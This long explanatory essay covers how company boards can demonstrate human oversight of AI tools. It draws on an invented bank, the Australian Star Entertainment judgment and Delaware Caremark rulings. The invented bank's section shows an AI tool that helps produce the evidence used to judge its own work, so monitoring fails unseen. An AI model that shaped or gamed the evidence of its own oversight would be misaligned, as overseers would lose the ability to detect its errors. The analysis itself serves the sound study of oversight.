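# How a board can demonstrate human oversight of an AI tool that takes part in the oversight

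## How an AI tool comes to oversee decisions it helped make

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor an AI system, judge its output, and correct or stop it. In a company, the board of directors is ultimately responsible for this oversight. Boards have recently begun to use AI themselves to shorten their papers, pick out warnings and write up their meetings. This creates a problem when the same tool helps make a business decision and also helps produce the information directors use to conclude that someone was monitoring the tool.

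### What a board does

A board is the small group of people who answer to shareholders for how a company is governed. Managers run the business from day to day, while the board sets its direction, appoints the chief executive and checks the managers' work. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, describes the board in its *G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance* (2023) as "chiefly responsible for monitoring managerial performance". It also gives the board oversight of risk management and of the arrangements that keep the company within the law. A bank's directors, for example, check that managers have a sound system for examining suspicious payments, but don't examine the payments themselves.

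Many directors do this part-time. Boards meet on 5 to 10 days a year, according to *AI and Corporate Governance* by the law scholar Kourabas (2025). Before each meeting, directors receive a set of papers called a board pack. The average pack is 220 pages long, according to *Effective board reporting* (Pantelides, 2026), guidance from the Chartered Governance Institute and the board-software firm Board Intelligence. Anecdotal reports suggest that directors have around four hours to read it, or little more than a minute a page. Of the people surveyed, 63% were not confident that the board had fully read and digested its pack. A participant in one of the guidance's roundtables said that the governance team collects the papers without reviewing them, leaving the sponsoring executive, who generally lacks the time, to check the content.

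So directors work from information that others select. *Should Non-Executive Directors Know as Much as Managers?* (Brennan, Kirwan and Redmond, 2016) defines the information gap as the difference between the company information available to management and what the board receives. In a Board Agenda magazine article, *Information asymmetry is good for effective boards* (Kirwan, Redmond and Brennan, 2017), the same scholars call board information "hearsay derived from secondary sources" but still think the gap helps outside directors to be effective. That defence is easier to accept while a director can question the manager who wrote the board paper.

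AI may widen the gap between management and the board before the board uses any AI tool itself. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models a chief executive who finds a problem and does not know whether she can solve it. She can ask the board for help, but asking suggests weak ability and makes the board more likely to replace her. A private AI adviser that can solve some problems gives her less reason to ask. In the model, shareholders do best to respond with a friendlier board that monitors less, so that she keeps talking to it. Giving the board AI as well weakens this effect, but reversing it takes a technology that improves directors' skills more than hers. The result is theoretical and does not show how large the effect is in real companies.

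### Five places where a tool can enter

A tool can summarise the board pack. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports a survey of 104 directors of US public companies. It found that 82% had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months, and roughly 30% had used it to summarise board books or meeting materials. People who write board papers also use AI for their executive summaries, so a director may be reading an AI summary of text that AI had already summarised.

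A tool can also filter the warnings that reach the board. Financial firms rely on machine learning to detect money laundering and fraud, the law professor Pierluigi Matera notes in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). Matera writes in *Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) that such systems "shape what is reported", and a board cannot consciously disregard a signal that never appears. A director who suspects that a summary is poor can still open the full paper in the board pack, but if the filter drops a warning, the director has nothing to check.

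An AI tool can also advise and challenge directors by suggesting questions for management or pointing out what a board paper omits. One of Pantelides's roundtable participants found AI "quite good at identifying the gaps". The risk is that a director who prepares from the tool's list of questions has no reason to think of the ones it left out.

A fourth possibility is that the board gives the tool a seat and, in the extreme case, a vote. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) mentions International Holding Company, a large firm in the United Arab Emirates, as an experiment with AI that observes the board. Most directors seem to want no more than that. In a survey of 777 Norwegian board members, described in *AI is in Norwegian boardrooms* (Kragh, 2026), three in four used AI in their board work, yet none of the groups surveyed wanted it as a decision-maker. A vote by the tool would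 at least be visible in the count, unlike the influence of its summaries on the directors' votes.

Lastly, a tool can turn a recording of the meeting into draft minutes with the action points marked. People outside the boardroom will later judge the meeting largely from those minutes.

Companies often do not know which of these is happening. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), produced with the Society for Corporate Governance, mainly surveyed company secretaries and in-house lawyers. Of 73 respondents at public companies, 71% could not say whether their directors had used AI for meeting-related work. Only 8% of 72 reported any expectation that a human would review AI output or check its accuracy. The 104 directors came from different companies, so subtracting one group's percentage from the other's would be misleading. Still, the people who keep companies' records seem to know little about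 how directors now prepare for meetings.

### The circularity problem

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when risks require it. Overseers need knowledge, time and authority to do this. The framework has a task layer, where the AI system and its users do the work, and an oversight layer, where other people, or the same people in another role, monitor the system. Technology may support the overseers, and the framework does not rule out a company using the same technology in both layers.

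The circularity problem arises when an AI tool helps produce the evidence people use to judge its work or the decisions it shaped. How much harm this does depends on whether the same fault affects both the decision and the evidence. If the mistake that led to a bad decision also keeps the problem from showing in the evidence, directors cannot use that evidence to tell whether the decision was good.

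Managers have always written reports on their own projects, but a board can question a manager. The law firm Goodwin's *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026) argues that directors can vet human sources, whose own duties and professional exposure back what they provide, while an AI tool offers neither assurance. It adds that a tool that frames what directors rely on becomes part of the board's own reporting system. Directors then have to oversee the tool as well as rely on it for information.

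### One quarter at Merrow Bank

In this invented example, Merrow Bank uses one AI tool to combat money laundering, the passing of criminal proceeds through ordinary accounts. In one quarter, its customers make a million payments. Four hundred of these belong to a laundering scheme using newly opened business accounts, and the tool misclassifies them as wages.

The tool first scores every payment for risk and raises an alert when a score is above a set threshold. It raises 2,000 alerts but misses 360 of the 400 laundering payments because they score too low. A director sees only the number of alerts, which is close to the previous quarter's. The director doesn't see the 998,000 payments under the threshold or the reasons for setting the threshold where it is.

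Next the tool recommends clearing 1,700 alerts, including those for the other 40 laundering payments, with a note that the accounts look like payroll. The bank's analysts read the recommendation before the payment history, and they agree in 1,683 cases. None of the 17 they reject belongs to the scheme. They may be showing automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), requires overseers to stay aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". A director sees that humans reviewed every alert and upheld 99% of the recommendations, a figure that could result from an excellent tool or from tired analysts. The director can no longer tell how long each review took or what the analysts would have concluded without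 the recommendation.

The bank then uses a feature of the same tool to monitor the results. It draws 500 of the 1,683 cleared cases, scores them again, and would now treat five differently. The second scoring repeats the first one's misreading of wages. The sample cannot include the 360 payments that never raised an alert, because the tool draws it only from alerts. The director sees that re-testing confirmed 99% of cleared cases, but not that the tool did the re-testing.

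Finally, the tool drafts the quarterly paper for the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts and internal controls. A compliance manager checks every number against the tool's dashboard and signs. The committee reads that alert volumes are stable, that humans reviewed every alert, that re-testing confirmed 99% of clearances, and that monitoring is effective. The figures are all correct, but all 400 laundering payments have gone through. Two directors ask good questions, and the manager answers them from the dashboard.

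According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseers notice it and interpret it correctly. At Merrow the information was not available, so the directors on the committee could not have noticed or interpreted it even by reading more closely.

The paper is weak evidence that the monitoring works, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the committee starts with even odds that it works, and that a clean report is 95% likely if it does and 93% likely if it is missing a scheme like this one, because the same blind spot affects every step. By Bayes's rule, a clean report should raise the committee's confidence from 50% to only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.93), or about 50.5%. Suppose instead that investigators who have never seen the tool's scores examine a sample drawn from all payments, large enough that they would miss a working scheme only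 30% of the time. A clean result from them would raise confidence from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30), or 76%. This doesn't prove that Merrow's tool is bad, but the same paper would give the directors of a bank whose tool worked perfectly no better grounds for saying so.

### Did it happen, did it work, and who can tell?

Three questions are often confused when a board says that it has human oversight. The first is whether oversight took place, meaning that people with the authority to act looked at the system and considered what they found. The second is whether it worked, meaning that it caught errors and reduced harm. The third is whether the board can show either of these to someone who was not there.

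At Merrow, analysts reviewed the alerts, a manager checked the paper and directors asked questions, but this oversight did not work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) states that "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight". Gaube and colleagues add that oversight structures can create an illusion of control, in which people carry the responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Oversight can also work without leaving any evidence. A director who phones a branch manager, hears something odd and has a payment stopped has overseen well, but the board cannot show that this happened if nobody writes it down.

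People want different kinds of proof, and a court hearing a claim against directors looks at their conduct. In Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, directors have a legal duty to monitor, and their liability depends on whether they acted in bad faith. After an August 2026 ruling in favour of Boeing's directors, Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advised boards to document their engagement with reported risks as it happens. Wachtell Lipton (2026), another law firm, read the ruling as a reminder that a documented good-faith effort protects directors. Akerman's *Operational AI Washing* contrasts two sample minutes. The first records that a technology officer gave an update and the board took no action, which in Akerman's view protects nobody. In the second, directors ask about a backlog in model validation and request written answers within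 30 days. Merrow's tool could draft accurate minutes of the second kind.

A regulator is more likely to ask whether the safeguard works, and at Merrow would want to know about the 400 payments. Showing that a safeguard works is harder than showing that someone attended a meeting. Gaube and colleagues note that the criteria for complying with oversight rules are hard to turn into tests.

An auditor needs material they can check without taking the word of whoever produced it. For much the same reason, the OECD considers it good practice for internal auditors to report to an independent audit committee. In ECGI's *Rethinking Board Oversight*, Kourabas and the law scholar Cheng-Yun Tsang go further and call for outside AI auditors to examine the AI that companies use, regularly and whenever a particular need arises.

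Shareholders can inspect almost nothing themselves. According to the OECD, they need regular, reliable and comparable information, detailed enough to assess management, and disclosing how a company monitors risk is increasingly considered good practice. Kourabas and Tsang would also require directors to declare that AI was used in the boardroom. Merrow's shareholders would learn from such a declaration that a tool was involved, but not that it had assessed its own work.

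### When participation does no harm

Much of what AI does for a board does not change the evidence that directors weigh. For example, a tool might number the pages, remind authors about overdue reports or put a finished report into the house typeface. If it makes a mistake, somebody will probably notice, and the mistake will not make the bank's monitoring look better than it is.

It is easy to cross this line without noticing. Pantelides lists converting a long report into the board's template as a helpful use of AI, which can "condense and reorder" the text. Condensing involves choosing what to leave out, so the guidance calls for the company secretary to check that the intended meaning has been kept. If the tool at Merrow had only laid out a report that independent investigators wrote, the committee could have relied on it. But once the tool picks the sample, determines what counts as a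 confirmed case or writes the statement that monitoring is effective, its errors can affect the evidence needed to detect them.

A board can test its oversight by supposing that the tool was wrong about the original decision and asking how a director would find out. If every way of finding out relies on the tool, its participation has undermined the evidence of oversight, no matter how many people signed the paper. If one way doesn't rely on the tool, much depends on whether anyone uses it. For example, the tool's summary of a report does limited damage when the full report is in the board pack and a director reads it, but more when directors have only a day to read a 220-page pack.

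## The Star Entertainment judgment on AI summaries of board papers

In *ASIC v Bekier*, decided on 5 March 2026, Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court of Australia became the first Australian judge to consider directors' use of AI to summarise board papers. Directors may be tempted to do this when they have only a day to read a long board pack. Justice Lee did not object to the help, but he expected directors to read and understand the papers as well. The case concerned Star Entertainment, a casino company, and its events took place before generative AI reached the public.

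### The casino's two risks

Star Entertainment Group runs casinos in Sydney and Queensland. Some of its biggest customers came through junkets, businesses that bring wealthy gamblers to a casino and often give them credit. The largest was Suncity. *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026), from the Australian companies regulator ASIC, puts Star's turnover from Suncity at about A$2.1 billion in the 2017 financial year and A$5.9 billion in 2019. Star gave Suncity its own gaming room, Salon 95, and kept dealing with the junket after executives learned of troubling conduct there. The accounting firm KPMG had also reported weaknesses in Star's money-laundering controls.

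The other risk came from bank cards. The card network China UnionPay banned customers from gambling with its cards. Star let them do so through National Australia Bank terminals on its premises and disguised the payments as hotel and entertainment spending. ASIC says customers obtained more than A$900 million this way between 2013 and 2019. UnionPay and the bank eventually asked Star to confirm that the cards were not funding gambling. Lee (2026), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)*, says Star's reply contained "inaccurate, incomplete and misleading representations".

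In December 2022 ASIC sued 11 of Star's current and former directors and officers under section 180(1) of the Corporations Act, which requires them to act with the care and diligence of a reasonable person in their position. Two executives admitted breaches before the trial. The remaining defendants were former chief executive Matthias Bekier, former general counsel Paula Martin and seven non-executive directors.

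Lee found that Bekier had mishandled the KPMG report and the risks in Salon 95, and had failed to take the UnionPay problem to the board. He rejected ASIC's other claims against Bekier, including one about credit for two junkets. He found that Martin had failed to inform the board properly about Suncity, had been involved in misleading the bank and had not told the board about it. She was also the company secretary and reported directly to the chair, so telling only the chief executive did not fulfil her duty, according to *Section 180 in action*, an account of the judgment by the law firm Mallesons.

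### Why the claim against the directors failed

Lee applied settled law to the seven directors. A director may rely on what managers report without verifying it, unless the director knows of something that would make a prudent person suspicious, or would know of it by taking ordinary care. Lawyers call this a red flag. Lee found that what these directors had been told did not oblige them to enquire further.

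The way ASIC framed its case also hurt it. Mallesons explains that in some allegations ASIC overstated the danger to Star at the time, for example by assuming that Star stood to lose its casino licences. In others, ASIC assumed that a reasonable director would have taken a drastic step, such as ending the junket arrangements, when Lee thought a milder step would have been reasonable. He also suspected hindsight bias in parts of the case.

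Suing managers and directors together created a further tension, because the more a manager conceals, the harder it is to show that a director ignored a warning. According to Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result*, ASIC argued that the two executives "manifestly let Star's Board down" by keeping things from it. ASIC maintained that the directors were liable all the same.

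The directors also argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to read hundreds of pages before each meeting, especially when critical papers arrived minutes beforehand. Lee rejected this argument. The directors won because of what they knew and what ASIC had alleged, so a director in a later case can't cite *Bekier* as permission to leave papers unread.

None of the seven appeared as a witness, and only the former chair swore an affidavit. Lee did not hold their silence against them, but he had to work out from documents what they had known. He gave particular weight to signed minutes, which Australian law treats as evidence of what happened at a meeting unless someone proves otherwise. He found "little by way of sustained scrutiny" in them. The one notable exception was Sheppard, a director who had pressed managers about how the company evaluated credit.

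In the penalty judgment, Lee warned against misunderstanding the result, which "did not involve any endorsement of the quality of the Board's governance". The burden was on ASIC to prove a breach, and it failed to, so the directors did not have to prove that their oversight was good. On the evidence Lee described, they would have struggled to do so.

### What the Centro ruling added

Lee answered the complaint about long papers by drawing on an earlier case, *ASIC v Healey* (2011), usually known as Centro. The directors of Centro, a shopping-centre group, had approved annual accounts that wrongly classed large debts due within a year as long-term. Justice John Middleton found that they had breached their duties. He accepted that directors may leave the preparation of accounts to others and need not have "infinite knowledge or ability". But each director must take "a diligent and intelligent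 interest in the information available", understand it and apply an enquiring mind. Directors have to approve the accounts themselves, so they could not rely on staff and auditors to understand the accounts for them.

Middleton also observed that a board can control the information it receives. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lee used this point against the Star directors. If the papers were too long or too late, the board could have told management to send shorter ones earlier.

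The same reasoning limits what an AI summary can excuse. Lee thought AI could relieve some of the overload, but Maddocks' *The unread board pack* (2026) reports his view that directors must receive papers they can digest without it. He described how a "modest bundle of papers designed to assist judgment" had turned into "an electronic publishing project". *AI and board reporting*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), reports his explanation that managers include everything partly to protect themselves from later criticism. A summary makes the pack easier for a director to manage but doesn't remove that incentive, and managers who expect AI to read the pack may include even more.

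Reading the full board papers can expose a bad summary, but it cannot reveal what managers left out of the papers. At Centro the mistake was in the accounts in front of the directors, and a careful reader with a basic knowledge of the company's debts could have found it. At Star some of the worst facts never reached the board. Gregory Hawkins, the former head of the Sydney casino, knew how Suncity's representatives were behaving in Salon 95 and did not inform the board at its meetings in July 2018 or August 2019. A director who read every page would have missed this, and so would an AI tool working from the same pages. To learn of such omissions, a board needs an independent channel, a way to receive information that does not pass through managers or the tool.

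### Lee's remarks on AI

Lee discussed AI at paragraphs 390 to 396 and 1956 of the judgment. He thought it "jejune to deny" that many directors were already using AI informally to prepare for meetings, and he saw "nothing inherently objectionable" in getting such help. He objected to "private reliance by them upon computer-generated distillations, unregulated by any agreed policy". He said boards should discuss the use of AI and adopt formal policies for it "rather than just wink at informal 'shadow' use". He wrote that the duty under section 180(1) "remains personal, and it requires informed human judgment".

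Private use matters because a board has several members partly so that one can notice what another misses. Suppose that each of five directors, reading alone, has a 40% chance of overlooking a warning in the pack. If their lapses are unrelated, all five will overlook it about 1% of the time (0.4 to the fifth power). If all five instead read the same AI summary and it omits the warning, they will all miss it. Real directors share some blind spots, so having five readers gives less protection than this calculation suggests. But directors who each use the same tool in private could lose that protection without anyone on the board realising.

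In paragraph 1956, quoted more fully by Shadow AI Watch (2026), a website on unapproved uses of AI, Lee called for transparency from managers as well as directors, covering how managers reduce information when preparing board packs and how directors reduce it when digesting them. Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, has suggested how a policy might make the managers' part transparent. In *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Bell (2026) proposes that managers tell the board whether they used AI in a paper, how they obtained and verified the output, and whether they consider it reliable. A director would then at least know when a summary was based on text that a tool had already condensed.

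These remarks were not necessary to decide the case, so they are obiter dicta, which other courts don't have to follow. Shadow AI Watch cites the law firm Wotton + Kearney for the same reading. The dates support it, since the conduct at issue was over by early 2020 and generative AI reached the public in late 2022. Lee therefore never had to decide whether a particular director had relied too heavily on an AI summary, and a judge who does may find it harder to say how much reliance is too much.

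The remarks have still been influential. Within a week, Joe Longo, then ASIC's chair, told a conference of directors that "every board needs to have a conversation about AI use". In a lecture in May 2026, Bell endorsed paragraph 394, where Lee called for formal policies. The speech and lecture don't bind courts either, but they show directors what the regulator and a senior judge now expect. The duty to read and understand board papers has stronger authority because it comes from Centro and older cases, and it would apply even if Lee had never mentioned AI.

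### Could a director rely on the summary?

A director might admit to reading only the summary and argue that relying on it was reasonable. Australia's Corporations Act provides a reliance defence in section 189, as does a Delaware statute. Section 189 presumes that reliance was reasonable if the director acted in good faith, independently assessed the information, and received it from an employee, a professional adviser or expert, another director or officer, or a board committee.

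An AI tool is none of these. Bell reads the section as covering advice that a person has given or prepared, and doubts that it offers a guaranteed safe harbour for AI output. If an employee uses AI to make the summary, the director may need reasonable grounds to believe the employee is competent in using AI as well as in the subject. The director must still assess the result independently, which Bell considers difficult when nobody can see the data or reasoning behind it. A summary of a board paper is easier to assess than an AI forecast because the director already has the paper and can compare the two, which also makes it harder to excuse a director who didn't.

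The business judgment rule protects directors who make an informed decision in good faith, but it is not much help either, because it requires the director to have consciously made a judgment. Bekier tried to use it at the trial and failed because, by his own evidence, he had not considered the matter. Bell thinks it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopts an AI tool's recommendation could invoke the rule.

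Some scholars also see a risk in not using AI. Patrick O'Malley has argued that, as AI makes more information available, whether directors were properly informed will increasingly depend on whether they used it. Andrew Godwin, another law professor, has raised the possibility of a duty to use AI. Bell accepts that consulting a suitable program may sometimes support a director's decision, especially one that turns on large volumes of data. But he thinks requiring boards to search everything available would be too prescriptive, because they often decide under time pressure and need only enough reliable information to make an informed choice. On either view, a director may have good reason to use a summary but still has to understand the material it summarises.

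### Penalties, appeals and guidance

On 17 June 2026 Lee set the penalties. According to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026), Bekier must pay A$700,000 and may not manage a company for six years. Martin must pay A$400,000 and is banned for seven years. The two executives who settled had received lighter penalties. Hawkins paid A$180,000 and was banned for 18 months, and the former finance chief, Harry Theodore, paid A$60,000 and was banned for nine months.

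Bekier and Martin filed appeals on 14 July 2026. ASIC has said it will not appeal the dismissal of its case against the seven directors. An appeal court may change the findings about the executives, but it would have little reason to revisit the passages on AI, because the findings don't depend on those passages.

AICD's *Star Entertainment Group* (2026) quotes from Lee's closing remarks on penalty, which are also relevant to directors. He wrote that governance failures seldom happen because information is entirely absent. More commonly, he wrote, someone sees the danger and doesn't raise the alarm, or people don't ask obvious questions. A summary could make people less likely to ask those questions by removing the detail that would have prompted them.

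The AICD had published its own research, *AI Use by Directors and Boards*, in December 2025, and Lee recommended it for "close reading". It describes individual directors experimenting informally with AI while their boards hold back. Many directors have no access to a secure company system or face restrictive policies, so a company's caution may lead its directors to use a public chatbot. In its commentary on the judgment, the AICD treats AI as a way to sharpen a director's thinking. One director, Tim Trumper, gave an AI model news of a takeover and public information about the company, and asked what the investor Warren Buffett and the strategy scholar Michael Porter would want to know. He thought the resulting questions "elevated the conversation". This use is safer than summarising, because directors can miss a problem if they rely on a poor summary but lose only a few minutes on a poor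 question.

In April 2026, researchers working for Bell checked the public board charters of 21 of Australia's largest listed companies and found no reference to generative AI in any of them. Some of these companies may have internal policies on its use, and several had published general statements on responsible AI. A board that has adopted a policy can easily produce it in court, along with the minute approving it. This would answer Lee's complaint about unregulated use, but a policy that shows what the board permitted does not show whether anyone read the papers.

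### What a director could produce afterwards

Suppose a director of Merrow Bank, the invented bank with the faulty tool for detecting money laundering, prepares for a meeting with an AI summary of a 220-page board pack. The summary leaves out a report on page 143 that employers have complained about unfamiliar businesses using their names on payroll payments. Two years later the laundering is discovered, and she has to show that she used her own judgment.

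She might begin with the log from the board's software, which shows that she had the pack open for four hours and reached page 143. This is decent evidence that she had access to the complaint but weak evidence that she noticed it, because the log would look the same if she had left the file open over dinner. Conversely, if she printed the pack and read it on a train, the log would show only a download, and she would look like someone who relied on the summary. A log showing page 143 on her screen could also help ASIC argue that she knew about the complaint or should have known. A note in the margin comparing the complaints with the previous quarter's would be more persuasive, provided that she wrote it herself.

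Questions are better evidence than screen time, since a director has to put them to someone who can answer. But Sharry and colleagues list drafting questions for the board among the practical uses of AI, so a sharp question may have come from the tool. The minutes may not show who asked it. The AICD and the Governance Institute of Australia advise, in a joint statement quoted by Bell, that minutes need not record each director's contributions. A silent director could then share the credit for a colleague's question, and the colleague would have no proof of asking it. A follow-up question is harder to prepare because it depends on the manager's answer, but it shows little if the director then accepts an answer taken from the tool's dashboard.

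Her best evidence would be a record of where she departed from the summary. Suppose she emailed the company secretary the evening before the meeting to say that the summary had left out the complaints on page 143 and that she wanted to discuss them. She could not have written this from the summary alone. The email's date would also help, because Lee preferred documents written at the time to later recollection. A director could still fake such a record by asking a second AI tool to find omissions, or by correcting trivial points at every meeting.

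The absence of such a record is harder to interpret. If the tool omits something material from one paper in 20, a director who carefully compares 60 papers a year with their summaries should find about three omissions. The chance of finding none is only about 5% (0.95^60), so an empty file would suggest that she wasn't comparing them. If the tool omits something from only one paper in 200, the chance of finding none is 74%, and an empty file would be normal. Until somebody measures how often the tool leaves things out, neither the director nor her critics can conclude much from an empty file.

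These records also count against a director who notices a problem and does nothing about it. Bell expects directors' own use of AI to bring "a new avalanche of discovery" (discovery is how parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's documents). At Star, the directors benefited from the lack of evidence that they had known enough to be suspicious. The email about page 143 would show that Merrow's director read the paper, but it would also prove that she had seen a red flag, and a court would ask what she did next.

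## Delaware's oversight duty when AI monitoring raises the warnings

If Merrow Bank were a Delaware company, its directors would have an oversight duty, which is a legal duty to see that the company has a working system for reporting serious risks and to respond to those reports. Shareholders who sue for a breach bring a Caremark claim, named after a 1996 case about a health-care company accused of paying doctors for referrals. Delaware judges have since applied the duty to directors of a bank, an ice-cream maker, a burger chain and an aircraft manufacturer. They have not yet applied it to directors of a company whose warnings come from AI, so Merrow's lawyers would have to argue from these cases.

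### Two ways to breach the duty

In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors breach their oversight duty if they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls", or if they set up a system but consciously failed to monitor it and so never heard of problems needing their attention. If a system exists, shareholders usually try to show that it produced red flags and that the directors ignored them.

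In both situations shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Justice Morgan Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, explained that even gross negligence, which Delaware company law treats as something like recklessness, is not enough. Many companies' charters excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but no charter can excuse disloyalty, and Delaware courts treat bad faith as disloyal.

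*Stone* concerned AmSouth, a banking group that had agreed to pay $50 million in fines and civil penalties after employees failed to report suspicious activity, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable*. The shareholders conceded that the directors had seen no red flags but argued that the bank had no proper monitoring system at all. The court found that it had one and upheld the dismissal of the claim. *Stone* is a very favorable precedent for Merrow's directors, because the court did not hold AmSouth's directors liable for failures they did not know about.

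### Blue Bell and McDonald's

Thirteen years later, the same court was much less forgiving in *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (2019), and let a case against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries go ahead. The company made only ice cream, and a listeria outbreak in 2015 killed three of its customers. According to the allegations, the board had no food-safety committee and no process of its own for overseeing food safety. Managers knew about the listeria, but "this information never made its way to the board" (Skadden, *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Director Oversight Obligation*, 2019). Directors now have to make a good-faith effort to oversee the risks most central to the business, which judges call "mission critical", and general updates from managers are not enough.

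The case became the first Caremark trial to finish, in late March 2026. A company vice president testified that Blue Bell had found possible listeria in 2011 and that the chief executive at the time stopped further testing and sold the ice cream, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026). Stopping the tests prevented further bad results that might have reached the directors. A bank manager can have the same effect by raising the threshold for alerts, a change that looks like routine tuning. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) still rated a win for the directors as highly probable. The court does not appear to have published a verdict by early December.

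*McDonald's* (2023) extended the duty to officers, the senior managers who run parts of the company. Shareholders had accused the former head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment, and the court held that officers must oversee their own areas and pass on serious warnings. Matera calls this extension debated but significant, because the officers in charge of compliance or technology often work closer to an AI system than the board does. A second McDonald's ruling that year favored the directors. Courts presume that a director who responds to a red flag acts loyally and in good faith, so responding poorly carries much less legal risk than not responding at all.

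Claims about ignored warnings can still survive a motion to dismiss. Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) describes a case in which Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick refused to dismiss claims that certain directors and officers of eXp World Holdings had failed to respond in good faith to clear signs of sexual misconduct.

### Boeing's two lawsuits

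Boeing's directors have faced claims under this duty twice, with opposite results. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's company cases, allowed shareholders to pursue a claim that the board had failed to oversee safety. Under a settlement, Boeing received $237.5 million and had to create a board committee for aerospace safety, with regular reports from management.

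In January 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737-9 at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts to reach defective rivets, had not put them back, and had not recorded the removal. Shareholders sued again, but this time the board had its new committee, which had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The full board had discussed safety at every meeting. The shareholders filled 95 pages with extracts from the resulting reports and argued that nearly every one was a red flag.

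Zurn dismissed the case on 13 August 2026. In her view, the shareholders' theory risked turning thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". A red flag must warn that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm, reach the directors, and resemble what later goes wrong. Many of the reports concerned general problems such as inexperienced staff, and others had nothing to do with door plugs.

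Zurn's treatment of false certifications shows how much discretion directors have. Boeing workers sometimes stamped a manufacturing step as properly completed when it was not. In 2023 managers told the board that the problem had held steady since 2021 and that their efforts had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Zurn still treated the problem as a risk managers were addressing rather than a red flag that required the board to act.

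None of this prevented the door plug from coming off the aircraft. After the accident, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) audited Boeing and alleged 97 instances of noncompliance. The directors' papers were enough to show a Delaware court that they had tried, but would not have shown the FAA that Boeing's quality controls worked. The papers came closer to showing this where managers reported that they were expanding a programme in which Boeing deliberately placed debris on aircraft for inspectors to find. This is a seeded error test, which measures how many deliberately placed mistakes reviewers find. Its results could show directors how often inspectors found the debris, which a count of completed inspections could not.

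### Transactions, complaints and safety data

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, May 2026) reported that no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about a failure to oversee AI risk. There appears to have been no such ruling since. The nearest 2026 decision was in a fraud case, where McCormick ruled on a company's false claims about its AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026).

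Whether a transaction-screening tool's failures create legal or business risk depends on what the tool looks for. Zurn distinguished business risks, where directors have wide discretion, from the risk of breaking the law, where they have none. The law requires banks to report suspicious payments, so a failing anti-money-laundering tool exposes Merrow to legal risk. If the same tool also looked for theft from the bank, its failures there would be closer to business risk.

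The Court of Chancery made this distinction in 2022, when it dismissed a claim against directors of the software company SolarWinds over a large cyberattack. The judge could imagine directors being liable for a business risk only in an "extreme hypothetical". *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, suggests that AI could create such a case. That is possible, but it would be a weak basis for a claim, and a bank's reporting obligations offer a stronger one.

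This distinction also makes the broadest version of the duty hard to accept. Meson (2026), in *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty*, argues that any decision to build or deploy AI is a Caremark event. That label seems a poor fit for a tool that writes advertisements, because its failures would rarely break the law or threaten the company, but it does suit a tool that decides which payments the bank reports.

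An AI system that sorts staff complaints would raise the McDonald's problem. Suppose it files harassment reports as ordinary workplace disputes, and the board sees only the number of harassment cases. The directors might not know about the misfiled reports. But if the head of human resources noticed the misfiling and kept quiet, that officer could face a claim even if the directors did not.

Safety data may already be incomplete when it reaches the AI. At Boeing, nobody recorded the removal of the bolts, so a tool that searched manufacturing records for bad entries would have found nothing to flag. It could have helped only if somebody had designed it to look for missing records, for instance by flagging that workers could not have replaced those rivets without opening the door plug.

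### Matera's argument about proof

Matera argues that AI changes how directors prove they met the legal standard, but not the standard itself. Directors must still act in good faith, but they do not have to understand a model's mathematics or guarantee that it works. When software does the monitoring, they have to show that they knew what it did, had someone validate it and review it periodically, and gave staff a way to report problems with it, because showing that managers were watching is no longer enough. Matera's article for the CLS Blue Sky Blog lists the likely evidence, including minutes of real discussions, performance reviews, validation records and a named person in charge.

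The Boeing ruling fits this argument well, since Zurn based her decision largely on the company's own papers. Matera also expects AI systems to leave fuller records, which could help either side. A log might show that directors asked for a test of the tool, or that they received a poor result and moved on to the next item. A court might even accept Merrow's quarterly paper, whose figures came from the tool, as proof of good faith because the directors honestly believed it.

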